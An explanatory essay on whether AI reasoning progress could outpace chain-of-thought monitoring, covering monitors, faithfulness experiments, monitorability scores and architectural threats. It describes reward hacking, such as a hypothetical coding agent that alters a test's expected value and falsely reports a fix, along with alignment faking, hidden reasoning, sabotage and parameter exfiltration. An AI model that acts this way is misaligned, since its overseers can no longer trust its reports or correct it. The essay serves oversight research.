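# Whether progress in AI reasoning could outpace the methods for checking it

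## Reasoning models and the text they write before answering

A reasoning model is a language model trained to write out intermediate reasoning before it answers or acts. Researchers call this text the chain of thought, or CoT. It may be anywhere from a few lines to hundreds of pages long, and is mostly in ordinary language. It tends to include material that doesn't appear in the final answer, such as abandoned approaches, arithmetic, and occasionally a plain statement that the model is about to cheat.

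Reading this text has therefore become one of the main ways to check what AI systems are doing. A checker can also look at a model's actions or the numbers inside the network, but OpenAI's researchers write in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) that they have so far relied on the CoT as well. Problem-solving has improved quickly since the first reasoning models came out in 2024, and the means of checking may not be keeping up. According to *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), several of the properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening. The way a language model computes explains both why the text is informative and why it might become less so.

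### How a model produces text

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The software first turns each token of the text so far into a long list of numbers. These lists then pass through a stack of layers, dozens in a large model and sometimes more than a hundred. Each layer adjusts each token's list, drawing on the lists for the tokens before it, and passes the result to the next layer. The numbers the network computes along the way are called activations, and they vary with the text. The parameters, billions of numbers fixed by training, determine what each layer does and stay the same for every text.

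The top layer produces a probability for every token in the model's vocabulary, and the software picks a token, usually by a weighted random draw. It then adds this token to the end of the text and runs the network again on the longer text. Each run through the layers, from bottom to top, is called a forward pass and yields one token, so a 500-token answer takes 500 passes.

The number of layers in a language model limits what it can do in a single pass. A narrated essay on the podcast LessWrong (Curated & Popular) (2026) compares this limit to multiplying 8,734 by 6,892 in your head, which most people cannot do. On paper, the problem is routine because you can split it into four smaller ones (8,734 times 2, times 90, times 800 and times 6,000), write down the results (17,468, 786,060, 6,987,200 and 52,404,000), and add them to get 60,194,728. A language model uses the text it writes in the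 same way, to hold intermediate results.

Nearly all leading models use a design called the Transformer, in which information moves up through the layers and across from earlier tokens to later ones, but never back down. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, a position paper by researchers from many laboratories and institutes, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) conclude that a result from a high layer can get back to a low one only if the model writes something down. Before it produces its first token, a model with 100 layers can carry out at most 100 steps in a row, each building on the one before. If it writes 1,000 tokens, the longest possible chain is 100 × 1,000, or 100,000 steps.

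A model's later layers can pass information back to its earlier layers only through the tokens it writes. A choice among 100,000 possible tokens carries at most about 17 bits of information, while the activations behind it contain thousands of numbers. A checker can read these tokens, but nothing in the model's design forces the text to make sense to a person. Korbak and colleagues attribute the readability of this text in current models to pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict enormous amounts of mostly human writing.

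### Training on results

At first, people got models to write out their reasoning by asking for it. The trick of telling a model to think step by step goes back to a May 2022 paper, *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*. In *Notes on OpenAI’s new o1 chain-of-thought models*, Willison describes reasoning models as a specialised extension of this trick. When asked to show its work, OpenAI's older model GPT-3 began to solve mathematics problems it had just got wrong.

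Reasoning models are trained to use this trick through outcome-based reinforcement learning, which rewards the final result and leaves the written reasoning ungraded. The model gets a problem whose answer software can check, such as a competition question with a known numerical answer or a programming task with a set of tests. It makes many attempts, each with its own CoT, and a checking program scores the results. The training algorithm then adjusts the model's parameters to make the token choices in high-scoring attempts more likely and those in low-scoring attempts less likely. This process is repeated over a very large number of problems.

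Training also changes the choices a model makes in its chain of thought (CoT). If attempts that double-check a sum reach the right answer more often, the model learns to double-check sums, even though nobody graded its reasoning.

According to *An Alien Mind*, by OpenAI's chief scientist (Pachocki, 2026), the first results that convinced the company it could scale up this kind of training came in mid-2023. The first product, o1-preview, was an early version of the model o1 and came out in September 2024. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) reported results on that year's AIME, an exam for the strongest American high-school mathematicians. The company's earlier model GPT-4o solved 12% of the problems on average, while o1 solved 74% with a single attempt at each. o1's accuracy rose with more reinforcement learning and with more time to reason before answering. Pachocki writes that,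 two years later, reasoning models operate computers and carry out research projects.

Leaving the CoT ungraded matters for checking as well as for performance. If a grader marked down every CoT in which the model mentions a plan to cheat, training could raise the score by making the model cheat less or by making it mention cheating less. Pachocki argues that without such a grader, training gives a model no *direct* incentive to keep misaligned ideas, meaning aims that its developers did not intend, out of the text. However, Pachocki does not expect the CoT to reveal any harmful tendencies that a model can act on without written reasoning.

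### Why OpenAI hid the reasoning of o1-preview

People who used o1-preview could not read its chain of thought. They got the answer and a model-written summary of the reasoning.

OpenAI hid the raw chain of thought (CoT) from customers but could still check it itself. In the 2024 announcement, the company argued that monitoring would work only if the model had "freedom to express its thoughts in unaltered form", so OpenAI could not train company policy or user preferences into the CoT. It also did not want to show users an unaligned CoT directly. These two aims conflict once the text is public, because customers will come across rude or alarming passages, which gives the company a reason to train them away. Korbak and colleagues likewise write that a developer with a visible CoT may start to supervise it so that it looks safe, for legal and reputational reasons, and may destroy its usefulness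 for monitoring.

OpenAI had commercial reasons too. The announcement listed user experience, competitive advantage and the option of monitoring, without ranking them. Pachocki's essay of September 2026 says the company designed the product mainly to protect the CoT from supervision pressure over the long term. A footnote gives a secondary reason, preventing distillation, in which a competitor trains its own model on the outputs of a stronger one. The essay is a senior insider's recollection from two years later. Both motives lead to the same product, so the product does not show which mattered more.

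The safety argument for hiding CoTs has persuaded others in the industry. The *Issue Brief* (2026) from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI developers, refrains from recommending that companies publish CoTs, to avoid creating outside pressure to sanitise them. Korbak and colleagues were less sure, because visible reasoning would let users notice and report problems, and their paper makes no recommendation either way. If developers hide CoTs, outsiders can check the raw text only with their permission.

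### A coding agent and its monitor

Much of the checking now concerns agents, which are models that use tools such as a command line or a file editor and work through many steps without a person in between. Suppose an online shop's program applies a 10% voucher twice, so that a basket worth 100 euros comes to 81 instead of 90. The shop's code includes a test, a small program that runs the calculation and compares the result with 90, and this test fails. A programmer asks a coding agent to fix the bug. The agent opens the pricing code, finds the discount logic spread over several files, and edits the test instead, replacing 90 with 81. Every test now passes, and the agent reports that it has fixed the bug, but the shop still undercharges customers who use the voucher.

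If this had happened in training, a program that checked only whether the tests passed would have given the attempt full reward. Researchers call this behaviour reward hacking.

A monitor is a second system, usually another language model, that reads a model's reasoning, actions or both and flags problems. For the shop's agent, software would first record the programmer's request and, depending on the set-up, the CoT, the commands and their results, the edits, and the closing message. The monitor gets this record and a standing instruction from the developer, who might explain what counts as tampering with a test and ask for a suspicion score from 0 to 10, a short reason and the passage that supports it. The monitor returns, say, a 9 and the line in which 90 became 81. Software then compares the score with a threshold. A lower threshold catches more tampering but raises more false alarms.

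UK AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) lists two responses to a flag, automated safeguards and human review. Which is useful depends on when the monitor runs. If it reads the record before the edit takes effect, software can block the edit, substitute a safer action, or have the agent try again. Korbak and colleagues note that when a second try takes few resources, even a monitor with many false alarms can be worth having. If the monitor reads the record afterwards, someone has to find the changed test and restore it.

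OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes a monitoring system for the company's own agents. It starts with activation probes, which are small detectors that work on the numbers inside the network, followed by a model-based reviewer, an investigative agent, an automated investigation and finally a human response. The trade publication IT Brief Australia reported that an earlier version covered tens of millions of records of internal coding work in five months. About 1,000 conversations set off alerts of moderate severity, many of them because staff were deliberately testing the monitor, and the company's safety oversight and security incident teams reviewed them. No real conversation reached the highest severity level. That version checked the agents' work after they had acted, and OpenAI was still aiming for faster checks.

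People can read a thousand flagged conversations but not tens of millions, and even one investigation may involve more text than they can read. *How reliably can AI audit AI?* (Hall and Thompson, 2026) describes how METR, an independent evaluation group, investigated the Hugging Face incident, a 2026 hack by a swarm of AI agents. The agents left about 1,300 transcripts, often millions of tokens long. A million tokens is roughly 750,000 English words, or 50 hours of reading at 250 words a minute. METR handed much of the analysis to AI models and spent about $400,000 on it.

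### Reasoning, actions or both

*Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), a report from UK AISI, distinguishes between monitors that review an agent's actions (its tool calls and outputs), monitors that review its chain of thought, and monitors that review both.

A monitor for the shop's agent could be given only the request and the CoT. If the agent writes that the discount code is a mess and that changing the number in the test will be quicker, the monitor flags the run and can report the agent's motive. Real examples can be just as blunt. Korbak and colleagues cite models that wrote "Let's hack" before exploiting a flaw. But because this monitor never sees the edit, it might well raise a false alarm if the agent wrote the same sentence and then repaired the pricing code. And if the agent writes only that the number in the test is out of date,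 the monitor cannot check whether that is true.

A monitor that sees only the agent's actions can see that it changed the test's number from 90 to 81, left the pricing code untouched, ran the tests successfully and then reported a repair it never made. In this small case, that is strong evidence against the agent, but most cases are less clear. Programmers often change tests for good reasons, such as a change in the shop's discounts, and an agent may alter thirty files in one run, including a single number in one test. To tell whether the new number is right, the monitor has to work out what the shop's program should do, which means solving part of the agent's problem itself.

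A monitor that sees both the CoT and the edit can compare the stated reason with the change itself. It can drop the false alarm when the pricing code shows a real repair, and it can recognise the tampering when the edit alone would look like routine maintenance. But it also has more to read, and a plausible explanation in the CoT might lead it to dismiss an edit that would have looked suspicious alone. How much weight the explanation deserves depends on its faithfulness, meaning how far the written reasoning reflects the computation that produced the edit.

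## Correct, faithful and monitorable reasoning

Checking a model's reasoning can mean at least three things. If a model multiplies 8,734 by 6,892 and writes out four partial products and their sum, a mathematics teacher would check the work for correctness, meaning whether each line is right. The teacher can do this with a calculator, without knowing anything about the model.

A researcher studying the model might instead ask whether it really got its answer by adding those four numbers. This is a question about faithfulness, which depends on what happened inside the network. In *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability*, Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues (2026) note that nobody can observe this computation directly, so they estimate faithfulness from the model's behaviour.

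A safety team may need to know only one thing about a model, such as whether it cheated on a test. *Monitoring Monitorability* (Guan, Wang and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) defines monitorability as "a monitor's ability to accurately predict a specified property of an agent's ...". *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues, 2026) adopts this definition and sorts the properties into three types: why the model gave an answer (influence), what steps it took (process), and what its output is like (outcome). A claim that a model is monitorable is incomplete unless it specifies the property, because the same chain of thought might reveal test tampering but give no sign of a bias against older patients.

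Legibility, or how easily a reader can follow the text, is separate from correctness, faithfulness and monitorability. Clear prose can contain a wrong step, misdescribe the model's computation, or leave out a fact the monitor needs. People still often treat readable reasoning as an explanation. *CoT Is Not Explainability* (2025) estimates that about a quarter of recent papers that build CoT into a model or dataset also regard it as a way to interpret the model. Among medical AI papers, the figure was 16 out of 42.

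### Cases where the properties come apart

A student who remembers from an old exam that the answer is 36 can still write a flawless proof of it, even though the proof did not produce the answer. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) found something similar in the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. They tried to predict its final answer from partial chains of thought in three ways: training a detector on its activations, cutting the reasoning short and making the model answer at once, and having another language model read the text so far. On MMLU-Redux, a broad multiple-choice exam that mainly tests recall, the first two methods could predict the answer much earlier than the third. DeepSeek-R1 went on writing what looked like deliberation after those two methods could already predict its answer.

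On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, all three methods started near chance and improved together. Boppana and colleagues measure the mismatch as the difference between how fast the detector's accuracy and the reader's accuracy rise as the text gets longer. It was 0.417 on MMLU-Redux and 0.012 on GPQA-Diamond, where a value near zero means that the text keeps pace with the model's internal state. So whether the same model's written reasoning is genuine or for show can depend on the question.

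Reasoning can also be faithful and wrong. Suppose the model writes 785,060 instead of 786,060 for one of four partial products, adds them up, and gives an answer that is exactly 1,000 too low. That error is good evidence that the model used the number it wrote down.

An unfaithful trace can still reveal that a model took a shortcut. METR's *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025) gives an invented example in which a model gets a hard problem with the clue "answer is 7 + 8 * 2". The model fails to solve the problem. It writes that in a dream it was supposed to multiply 8 by 2 and, later, that it wonders what 16 plus 7 is. It then answers 23. The dream is made up, but a reader can easily see that the answer didn't come from solving the problem.

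Measurements of faithfulness and monitorability can also diverge. Lewis-Lim and colleagues had three language models predict how a reasoning model would answer a question, given its answer to a similar one. For Olmo3-7B, the predictions were right 64.2% of the time without its CoT and 77.9% with it. The CoT thus cut the predictors' error rate from 35.8% to 22.1%, and this 38% reduction is the faithfulness score. After one kind of training that shortened the CoT by about 70%, the score fell to around 21%, mostly because the model's answers had become less consistent. But when a monitor read CoTs for signs that a user's opinions had swayed the answer, no model trained to write less had a monitorability score more than 0.08 below its original version's, on a scale from 0 to 1.

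### Anthropic's hint experiment

The best-known evidence of unfaithful reasoning comes from *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), by Chen and colleagues at Anthropic. They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint. The hints pointed to wrong answers, according to *Reasoning for No Reason*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. A hint might be a remark that a Stanford professor favours option A, or grading code that accepts only A. When a model switched to the hinted answer, the researchers assumed the hint had caused the switch and checked whether the CoT mentioned it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%.

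Anthropic had run a similar test for the system card of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the safety document it published with the model. In that test, the clue gave the right answer to a question the model had previously got wrong. According to METR, Anthropic counted 60% of the CoTs as faithful when the clue was a professor's opinion and 0% when it was a piece of grading code.

Part of this apparent unfaithfulness may have been lucky guessing. METR ran Claude 3.7 Sonnet twice on 198 questions without any clue. Of the 52 questions it got wrong the first time, it got 16 (31%) right the second time. The system card's method would have counted those 16 as cases where the model used a clue and concealed it. Anthropic's later work corrects for guessing, but METR points out that the correction assumes a model guesses evenly among the options, when it may already have ruled out one or two.

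These results also have a more basic limitation as evidence about monitoring. A model can take in "the answer is A" in a single forward pass, so it doesn't need to write about it. The experiment shows that a CoT can leave out an influence that changed the answer, but not that a model could leave out a plan that takes many steps to work out.

### METR's reply

METR replaced the multiple-choice questions with 199 hard mathematics problems whose answers are whole numbers. For each model, it kept only the problems that the model failed in all ten attempts without a clue, so a correct answer with a clue almost certainly came from the clue. METR also wrote 131 clues, ranging from small puzzles to plain statements of the answer, and measured how often each model could work out a clue without written reasoning. The Anthropic clues that METR reused were trivial for every model it tested.

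METR also used a looser standard of faithfulness. A CoT passed if it included a statement that the model had used the clue or showed every major step of working the clue out, so the dream example would pass. In 21,272 attempts with clues that the models could not use without written reasoning, METR found three CoTs that plausibly failed.

To test whether CoTs can be monitored, METR gave OpenAI's o3 the problem, the CoT and the answer, but not the clue, and had it judge whether the model being tested had used one. o3 detected 99.3% of the attempts that used a clue and correctly cleared 96.2% of those that didn't. It still detected 99% on average when the clue was easy enough to use without written reasoning, even though many of those CoTs were unfaithful.

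These figures probably overstate how well monitoring works. The models tended to ignore the clues, so METR insistently told them to use the clues, which may have led them to write about the clues more than they otherwise would. The honest attempts also came from different prompts and easier problems, and o3 might have picked up on those differences. METR calls clue use a "rather strained" stand-in for dangerous behaviour. It also expects readers to miss some simple influences entirely, such as the effect of an applicant's race or sex on a model's review of a CV.

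Bürger and colleagues found that this can happen even on tasks where the model does need its CoT. They had Qwen3-8B use a patient's records to choose among ten thyroid conditions, then removed one entry at a time to see how much less often it reached the right diagnosis. In cases where the model had less than a 1% chance of giving the right diagnosis without a CoT, the patient's sex influenced at least 19% of the correct answers, and an entry about the hormone thyroxine influenced at least 24%. The CoTs almost never treated either as a factor.

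The two results are compatible. METR's harder clues took work to decipher, and the model did that work in the text, whereas a patient's sex can slightly influence many steps without any of them being about it. Bürger and colleagues suspect that a property becomes visible once the model has to devote enough consecutive steps to it, unless something else has made the text unreadable or deceptive. They tested only harmless tasks and models of up to 31 billion parameters, so it is still unknown how much deliberate misbehaviour would need that many consecutive steps.

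### A score for monitorability

A monitor can miss bad traces and it can flag harmless ones, so Guan and colleagues' score combines two rates. The true positive rate (TPR), or recall, is the share of traces with the property that the monitor flags. The true negative rate (TNR), or specificity, is the share of traces without the property that it leaves alone. Where every trace has a known label, the score is the simple product, as *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) also uses it:

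g-mean² = TPR × TNR

The name refers to the geometric mean of the two rates, √(TPR × TNR), which the score squares.

Suppose a monitor reads 200 traces, 100 from agents that cheated and 100 from agents that didn't. It flags 80 of the first group and 10 of the second. Its true positive rate (TPR) is 80/100 = 0.8, its true negative rate (TNR) is 90/100 = 0.9, and its g-mean² is 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. A monitor that flagged all 200 traces would be right half the time but score 0, because its TNR would be 0. A monitor that flagged nothing would also score 0, because its TPR would be 0. METR's clue detector would score about 0.96.

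The score does not depend on how common cheating is. This makes tests easier to compare, but the score is a poor guide to the workload. If only 10 of 10,000 traces were bad, the same monitor would catch 8 of them and raise 999 false alarms, and its score would still be 0.72.

Counting false alarms can considerably change how well a monitor appears to perform. *Chain-of-Thought Monitoring Can Be Unreliable in Implicit-Influence Settings* (Duzan and Stickland, 2026) compared nudges that a model had to pick up for itself with nudges it was told to follow. In one setting, the explicit nudge raised the monitor's recall by 46 percentage points but raised g-mean², which also accounts for false alarms, by only 0.33. The monitor also flagged models that wrote about the nudge but didn't act on it.

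Influence needs a more complicated formula because nobody can label the individual traces. If a model answers A after a hint towards A, it might have answered A anyway. Guan and colleagues therefore compare answers with and without the hint. Let X = 1 if the prompt contains the hint, Y = 1 if the model gives the hinted answer, and Z = 1 if the monitor decides from the CoT that the hint influenced the answer. Lewis-Lim and colleagues restate the definition as follows:

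- Total effect: TE = P(Y=1 | X=1) − P(Y=1 | X=0). This is how much the hint raises the rate of the hinted answer.
- Minimum share of hinted answers that the hint caused: R = TE / P(Y=1 | X=1).
- Adjusted recall: TPR_mc = min(1, P(Z=1 | X=1, Y=1) / R). The monitor gets full marks if it flags at least this minimum share.
- Score: g-mean² = TPR_mc × √(TNR₀ × TNR₁), where TNR₀ = P(Z=0 | X=0) and TNR₁ = P(Z=0 | X=1, Y=0).

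The calculation covers only questions where the hint has a positive effect. If a model answers A 20% of the time without the hint and 60% with it, the total effect is 0.4, and R is 0.4/0.6, or two thirds. If the monitor flags half of the hinted answers, the adjusted recall is 0.5 divided by two thirds, which is 0.75. With a TNR₀ of 0.95 and a TNR₁ of 0.90, the score is 0.75 × √(0.95 × 0.90), or about 0.69.

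This recall figure is a best case, as *Learning to Be Monitored* (2026) shows. In the example, the model gives 60 hinted answers in 100 attempts with the hint, and the monitor flags 30 of them. Suppose the hint caused exactly 40 of the 60. If all 30 flags fall on those 40, the monitor has caught 75% of them. But 20 of the flags could have fallen on the 20 answers the model would have given anyway, in which case the monitor has caught only 10 of the 40, or 25%. Collecting more samples does not eliminate this range.

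OpenAI has since applied the score to a suite of evaluations. The score depends on both the model and the monitor, so a low one may mean that the chain of thought lacks the information the monitor needs or that the monitor failed to use it.

### What the text has to contain

*Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* (Anwar, Bakker and colleagues, 2026) separates these two explanations. It starts with an ideal monitor, which makes the best possible use of whatever it reads, and analyzes how much more accurate that monitor becomes when it reads the CoT as well as the prompt. The main tool is mutual information, which measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another.

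Some properties depend only on the prompt and the output, such as whether a piece of code evades a test. If the chain of thought (CoT) adds no information about the output beyond what the prompt provides, it adds none about such a property either. Positive mutual information between the CoT and the output, given the prompt, is therefore necessary for the CoT to help a monitor detect such a property.

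It isn't sufficient, because the information may be about something else. Imagine that the coding agent from the online shop makes two independent choices, each with even odds. It either repairs the pricing code or tampers with the test, and it writes its closing message in either English or French. If the CoT reveals only the language, it carries one bit of information about the output and none about the tampering. With X now standing for the prompt, Z for the CoT, O for the output and Y for the property, the general rule is:

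I(O; Z | X) = I(Y; Z | X) + I(O; Z | Y, X)

In the example, the equation becomes 1 = 0 + 1. If the model can't do a task without its CoT, the left side must be above zero, but this doesn't determine how it is divided between the two terms on the right. This limits the argument that necessary reasoning must be monitorable.

Only the term I(Y; Z | X) can help the monitor. Anwar and colleagues prove that the gain in accuracy is at most √(2 × I(Y; Z | X)), with I in nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits). At 0.02 nats, a CoT could add at most 20 percentage points, and it may add none. For example, if reading the CoT moves the estimated chance of tampering from 10% to 20% in some cases and to 5% in others, the best yes-or-no guess is still "no tampering" every time. A monitor that reports suspicion scores could still use the difference to prioritize traces for human review.

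A real monitor falls short of the ideal for two reasons. One is the information gap, where the monitor misreads what the CoT implies about the model's output. The shop's agent might write "apply the usual fix" and then edit the test, while the monitor predicts a repair to the pricing code. The other is elicitation error, where the monitor would misjudge the output even if it were given the exact output. It might correctly predict that the agent will change 90 to 81 but fail to identify the right price. The accuracy lost is at most √(2ε), where ε is no larger than the sum of the two errors.

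Using a copy of the model as its own monitor removes the information gap, at least in theory, because the copy's predictions of the output match the original's. Reducing elicitation error requires a more capable monitor, more computing time or better instructions. Anwar and colleagues expect elicitation error to be the bigger problem for current models, which aren't very good at hiding messages in their reasoning.

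Their proofs do not cover whether a hint influenced an answer, which is the question in the hint experiment. A model that answers A produces the same output whether it relied on the hint or on its own knowledge, so the influence cannot be determined from the output alone.

### Readable steps and important steps

Anwar and colleagues also found that a CoT can be easy to read but contain little of the reasoning behind the answer. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on programming tasks, rewarding it only for passing tests it could see. A language model judge then rated its CoTs 4.0 out of 4 for legibility but 0.8 for coverage, or how completely they set out that reasoning.

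Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026) looked at individual reasoning steps in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*. In one solution to a geometry problem, the model wrote that it might have made an error in the problem setup, and later that its error might be in the coordinates of point A. The first remark did not change the model's chance of reaching its final answer. The second, which looks equally important, raised that chance from about 52% to 94% because it led the model to a sign error.

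To measure this, Du and colleagues stopped the model after each step and had it finish the problem 50 times from there. They measured a step's importance by how much it changed the share of runs that ended in the original answer. They counted a step as consequential if they were at least 95% confident that it changed this share by more than 10 percentage points. In solutions by the small model Qwen3-1.7B, with its thinking mode off, only 1.8% of steps met this threshold.

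Language models were poor at finding those steps from the text. Du and colleagues scored how well each judge ranked consequential steps above the rest, and compared the result with a noise ceiling, roughly the best score possible given the random variation in the reruns. The best judge without task-specific training reached about a ninth of the ceiling. Training helped, but unevenly. Trained judges scored 0.28 to 0.30 on solutions that ended in a wrong answer, roughly half the ceiling of about 0.6, but only 0.065 to 0.10 on solutions that ended in a right answer, where the ceiling was 0.51 to 0.64. Mistakes may be easier to spot than insights, and the consequential step in a wrong solution is often the line that states the final answer, which is easy to identify.

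Du and colleagues also combined this method with the hint test. They gave Qwen3-1.7B, now with thinking mode on, 100 moral dilemmas with a cue that suggested an answer. With the cue in the prompt, the share of responses with at least one consequential step fell from 58% to 15%. Most of these CoTs made no measurable difference to the answer, including those that mentioned the cue.

These models are small and work mostly on mathematics. Importance in this sense also differs from logical necessity. A proof may depend on a step that scores zero because the model would have written something equivalent on almost every attempt. A judge that marks such a step as important has correctly identified what the proof needs but misjudged the step's importance to the model.

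## The argument that checking will fall behind

A monitor that reads a chain of thought can catch only what the text reveals. The argument that checking will fall behind problem-solving starts from that limit. It has four premises and a conclusion:

1. AI systems are getting better at solving problems, and quickly.
2. Part of this gain does not pass through readable text.
3. Current checking depends on that text.
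4. Checkers, and the methods that might replace reading the text, improve more slowly than problem-solving.
5. Therefore, the amount of reasoning that escapes checking grows.

People close to the work hold versions of this view. Pachocki writes that OpenAI's ability to rely on CoT monitoring is "progressively diminishing", and expects a lack of confidence in monitoring to increasingly hold back AI progress. *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, 2026) draws on interviews with 25 experts from AI developers, government, NGOs and academia, and identifies more than twenty ways in which oversight could get worse. Taylor and colleagues consider each one uncertain, but expect oversight as a whole to degrade unless someone intervenes. Some of the argument's premises have much better evidence than others.

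### How fast problem-solving is improving

The research organisation Epoch AI combines the results of many benchmarks into a single index. Since the first reasoning models came out in September 2024, the top score has risen by about 14 points a year. The best non-reasoning models, from GPT-4 in March 2023 to GPT-4.5 in February 2025, gained about 6 points a year. On this index, Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) scores 130 and GPT-5 (August 2025) scores 150.

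Epoch fitted its line to record-setting models released up to June 2026. Extending the line to 3 September, when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, gives a score of about 165. Lee put Astra at 166 in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, so the trend had held. Progress differs by field, though. Astra's mathematics score of 170 was a record, but it scored 164 in software engineering, below the 167 of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1.

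METR uses a more concrete measure, the time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a horizon on software tasks of about five hours for Claude Opus 4.5 and about 12 hours for Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later. The second figure is very uncertain, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours, because METR had few tasks long enough to test such a model. By November METR had added longer and more open-ended tasks, and *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that capabilities are also getting harder to measure.

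The most serious objection is that benchmarks exaggerate what models can do in ordinary work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, converted index scores into time horizons and compared them with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At an 80% success rate, the converted horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal one and 41 times as long as Google's. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on real tasks from Epoch's work. None of them, including the two at the top of Epoch's index, met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. OpenAI's internal horizon did grow between June and October 2026, but much more slowly than the extrapolations predicted, so problem-solving is improving in real work too, though the pace is harder to measure.

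### The text and its substitutes

Pachocki reports that better pretraining has made OpenAI's models much smarter even when they write no reasoning. But Epoch's figures suggest that a good deal of the recent gain came through written reasoning, since the pace of progress more than doubled once models learned to reason in writing. An ordinary Transformer also has to write down long chains of steps, which limits how much of the gain can occur without written reasoning.

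It is easier to establish that current checking depends on the text. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) reports that reading the CoT can be far more effective than watching only a model's actions and outputs. Taylor and colleagues call the CoT the most informative signal currently available. But a monitor does not need it when an action is obviously harmful. If an agent starts deleting a company's backups, software can stop it without knowing why. Taylor and colleagues therefore treat monitoring actions as a minimum for oversight, but not sufficient on its own.

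The evidence is thinnest for the premise that checkers and substitute methods improve more slowly. Taylor and colleagues find that methods for reading a model's internals are not yet mature enough to make up for losses elsewhere. Some developers already use simple probes in products, but the more advanced techniques remain experimental. Most attempts to train models to report their own misbehaviour are at an early stage. This evidence covers only how good the methods are now, and an immature method might improve quickly. Most monitors are language models, so they benefit from general progress. Pachocki also points out that CoT monitoring came out of work on reasoning models.

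Checking could still fall behind because reinforcement learning works best where software can mark the answer. It is harder to apply where success is vague or slow to confirm, as is often the case in designing a good check. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of them useful. If this pattern persists, models will improve at solving problems faster than they improve at helping people check the solutions.

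Another objection to the conclusion is that more unchecked reasoning need not mean more harm. According to Axios' *AI models are becoming unknowable* (2026), models may be getting safer while they get harder to monitor. Pachocki describes Astra as significantly better aligned than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. But OpenAI has relied heavily on models' chains of thought to study how they behave in unfamiliar situations. As chains of thought become weaker evidence, confirming that a new model is better aligned also becomes harder.

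### Two grounds for optimism

In a July 2025 position paper, Korbak and colleagues gave two reasons to think that a chain of thought can expose misbehaviour.

One is that some tasks are too hard for a model to do without writing, because it needs the text as working memory. Korbak and colleagues argue that current models have the "externalised reasoning property", meaning that a Transformer must use its CoT in this way for sufficiently difficult tasks, and that people can by default understand what it writes.

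This helps with safety only if the most dangerous acts are also difficult. Korbak and colleagues think many of them are, especially those that require a model to plan ahead and avoid detection, such as sabotage or copying its own parameters out of a company's servers. They leave open whether the most serious harms in general need difficult reasoning. They also warn that the property guarantees only that some of the reasoning appears in the text, so a model might write down the innocent part and do the incriminating part internally. Bürger and colleagues' thyroid experiment showed a mild version of this.

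The other reason is propensity, the tendency of models to write down their intentions even when they don't need to. Korbak and colleagues cite an agent that fell for instructions planted on a website and wrote, "I'm transferring money because the website instructed me to". Researchers have also used CoTs to find models that only pretended to share their developers' goals, and models that had noticed they were being tested. In a later talk, *Chain of Thought Monitorability for AI Safety*, Korbak (2025) made the stronger point that models struggle to suppress information even when told to.

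Korbak and colleagues could not tell how much of monitoring's success so far came from models needing to reason in text and how much from their propensity to do so. The answer affects how long that success will last. The need weakens only as models get better at reasoning without text, and developers can test for that. A change in training could remove the propensity between one model and the next.

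### Threats to the written reasoning

The paper lists four developments that could make CoTs less useful:

- Drift from further reinforcement learning. Training on results rewards text that helps the model reach the right answer, whether or not a person can follow it. With enough of this training, the text may move away from ordinary English.
- Direct supervision. A developer may grade the reasoning itself, for example to make it shorter or less offensive.
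- Indirect pressure. The same parameters produce the reasoning and the answer, so training a model to give answers that look good may also change its reasoning. Developers who use a monitor to find and fix problems may, over many training runs, end up with the problems that the monitor misses.
- New architectures. A model that can carry out long chains of steps internally might not need to write any of them down.

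Korbak and colleagues add that a model that understands its own situation might hide its reasoning deliberately.

By September 2026, two of the items on this list were relevant to a leading model. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI had used looped Transformers in Astra. This form of recurrent depth runs the same layers several times per token, so that more computation happens before any text appears. Several safety experts told Fortune they were alarmed because other companies might copy the design and take it further, until people could no longer read any of the reasoning. Their alarm did not depend on the design necessarily making Astra itself harder to monitor. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who runs the forecasting group AI Futures Project, urged Pachocki to lead work on an industry standard for monitorability.

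The second is supervision, which has returned in a form that is hard to avoid. Pachocki says that models now mix their reasoning with tool use and with messages to people and other AI systems. OpenAI has to supervise many of those messages, which makes it harder to keep the reasoning separate from the text it supervises. Pachocki gives two other reasons for relying less on CoTs: models have become better at manipulating their own reasoning, and they can do more without writing it out. Researchers disagree about how much of the problem is caused by greater capability itself.

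### What "outpace" measures

A comparison of speeds needs a common unit, and AI capability doesn't have one. *General capability* (Lewis, 2026) argues that no existing measure works like a thermometer, on which each extra degree means the same amount of extra heat. A higher benchmark score is some evidence that a model is better, but it doesn't show how much better.

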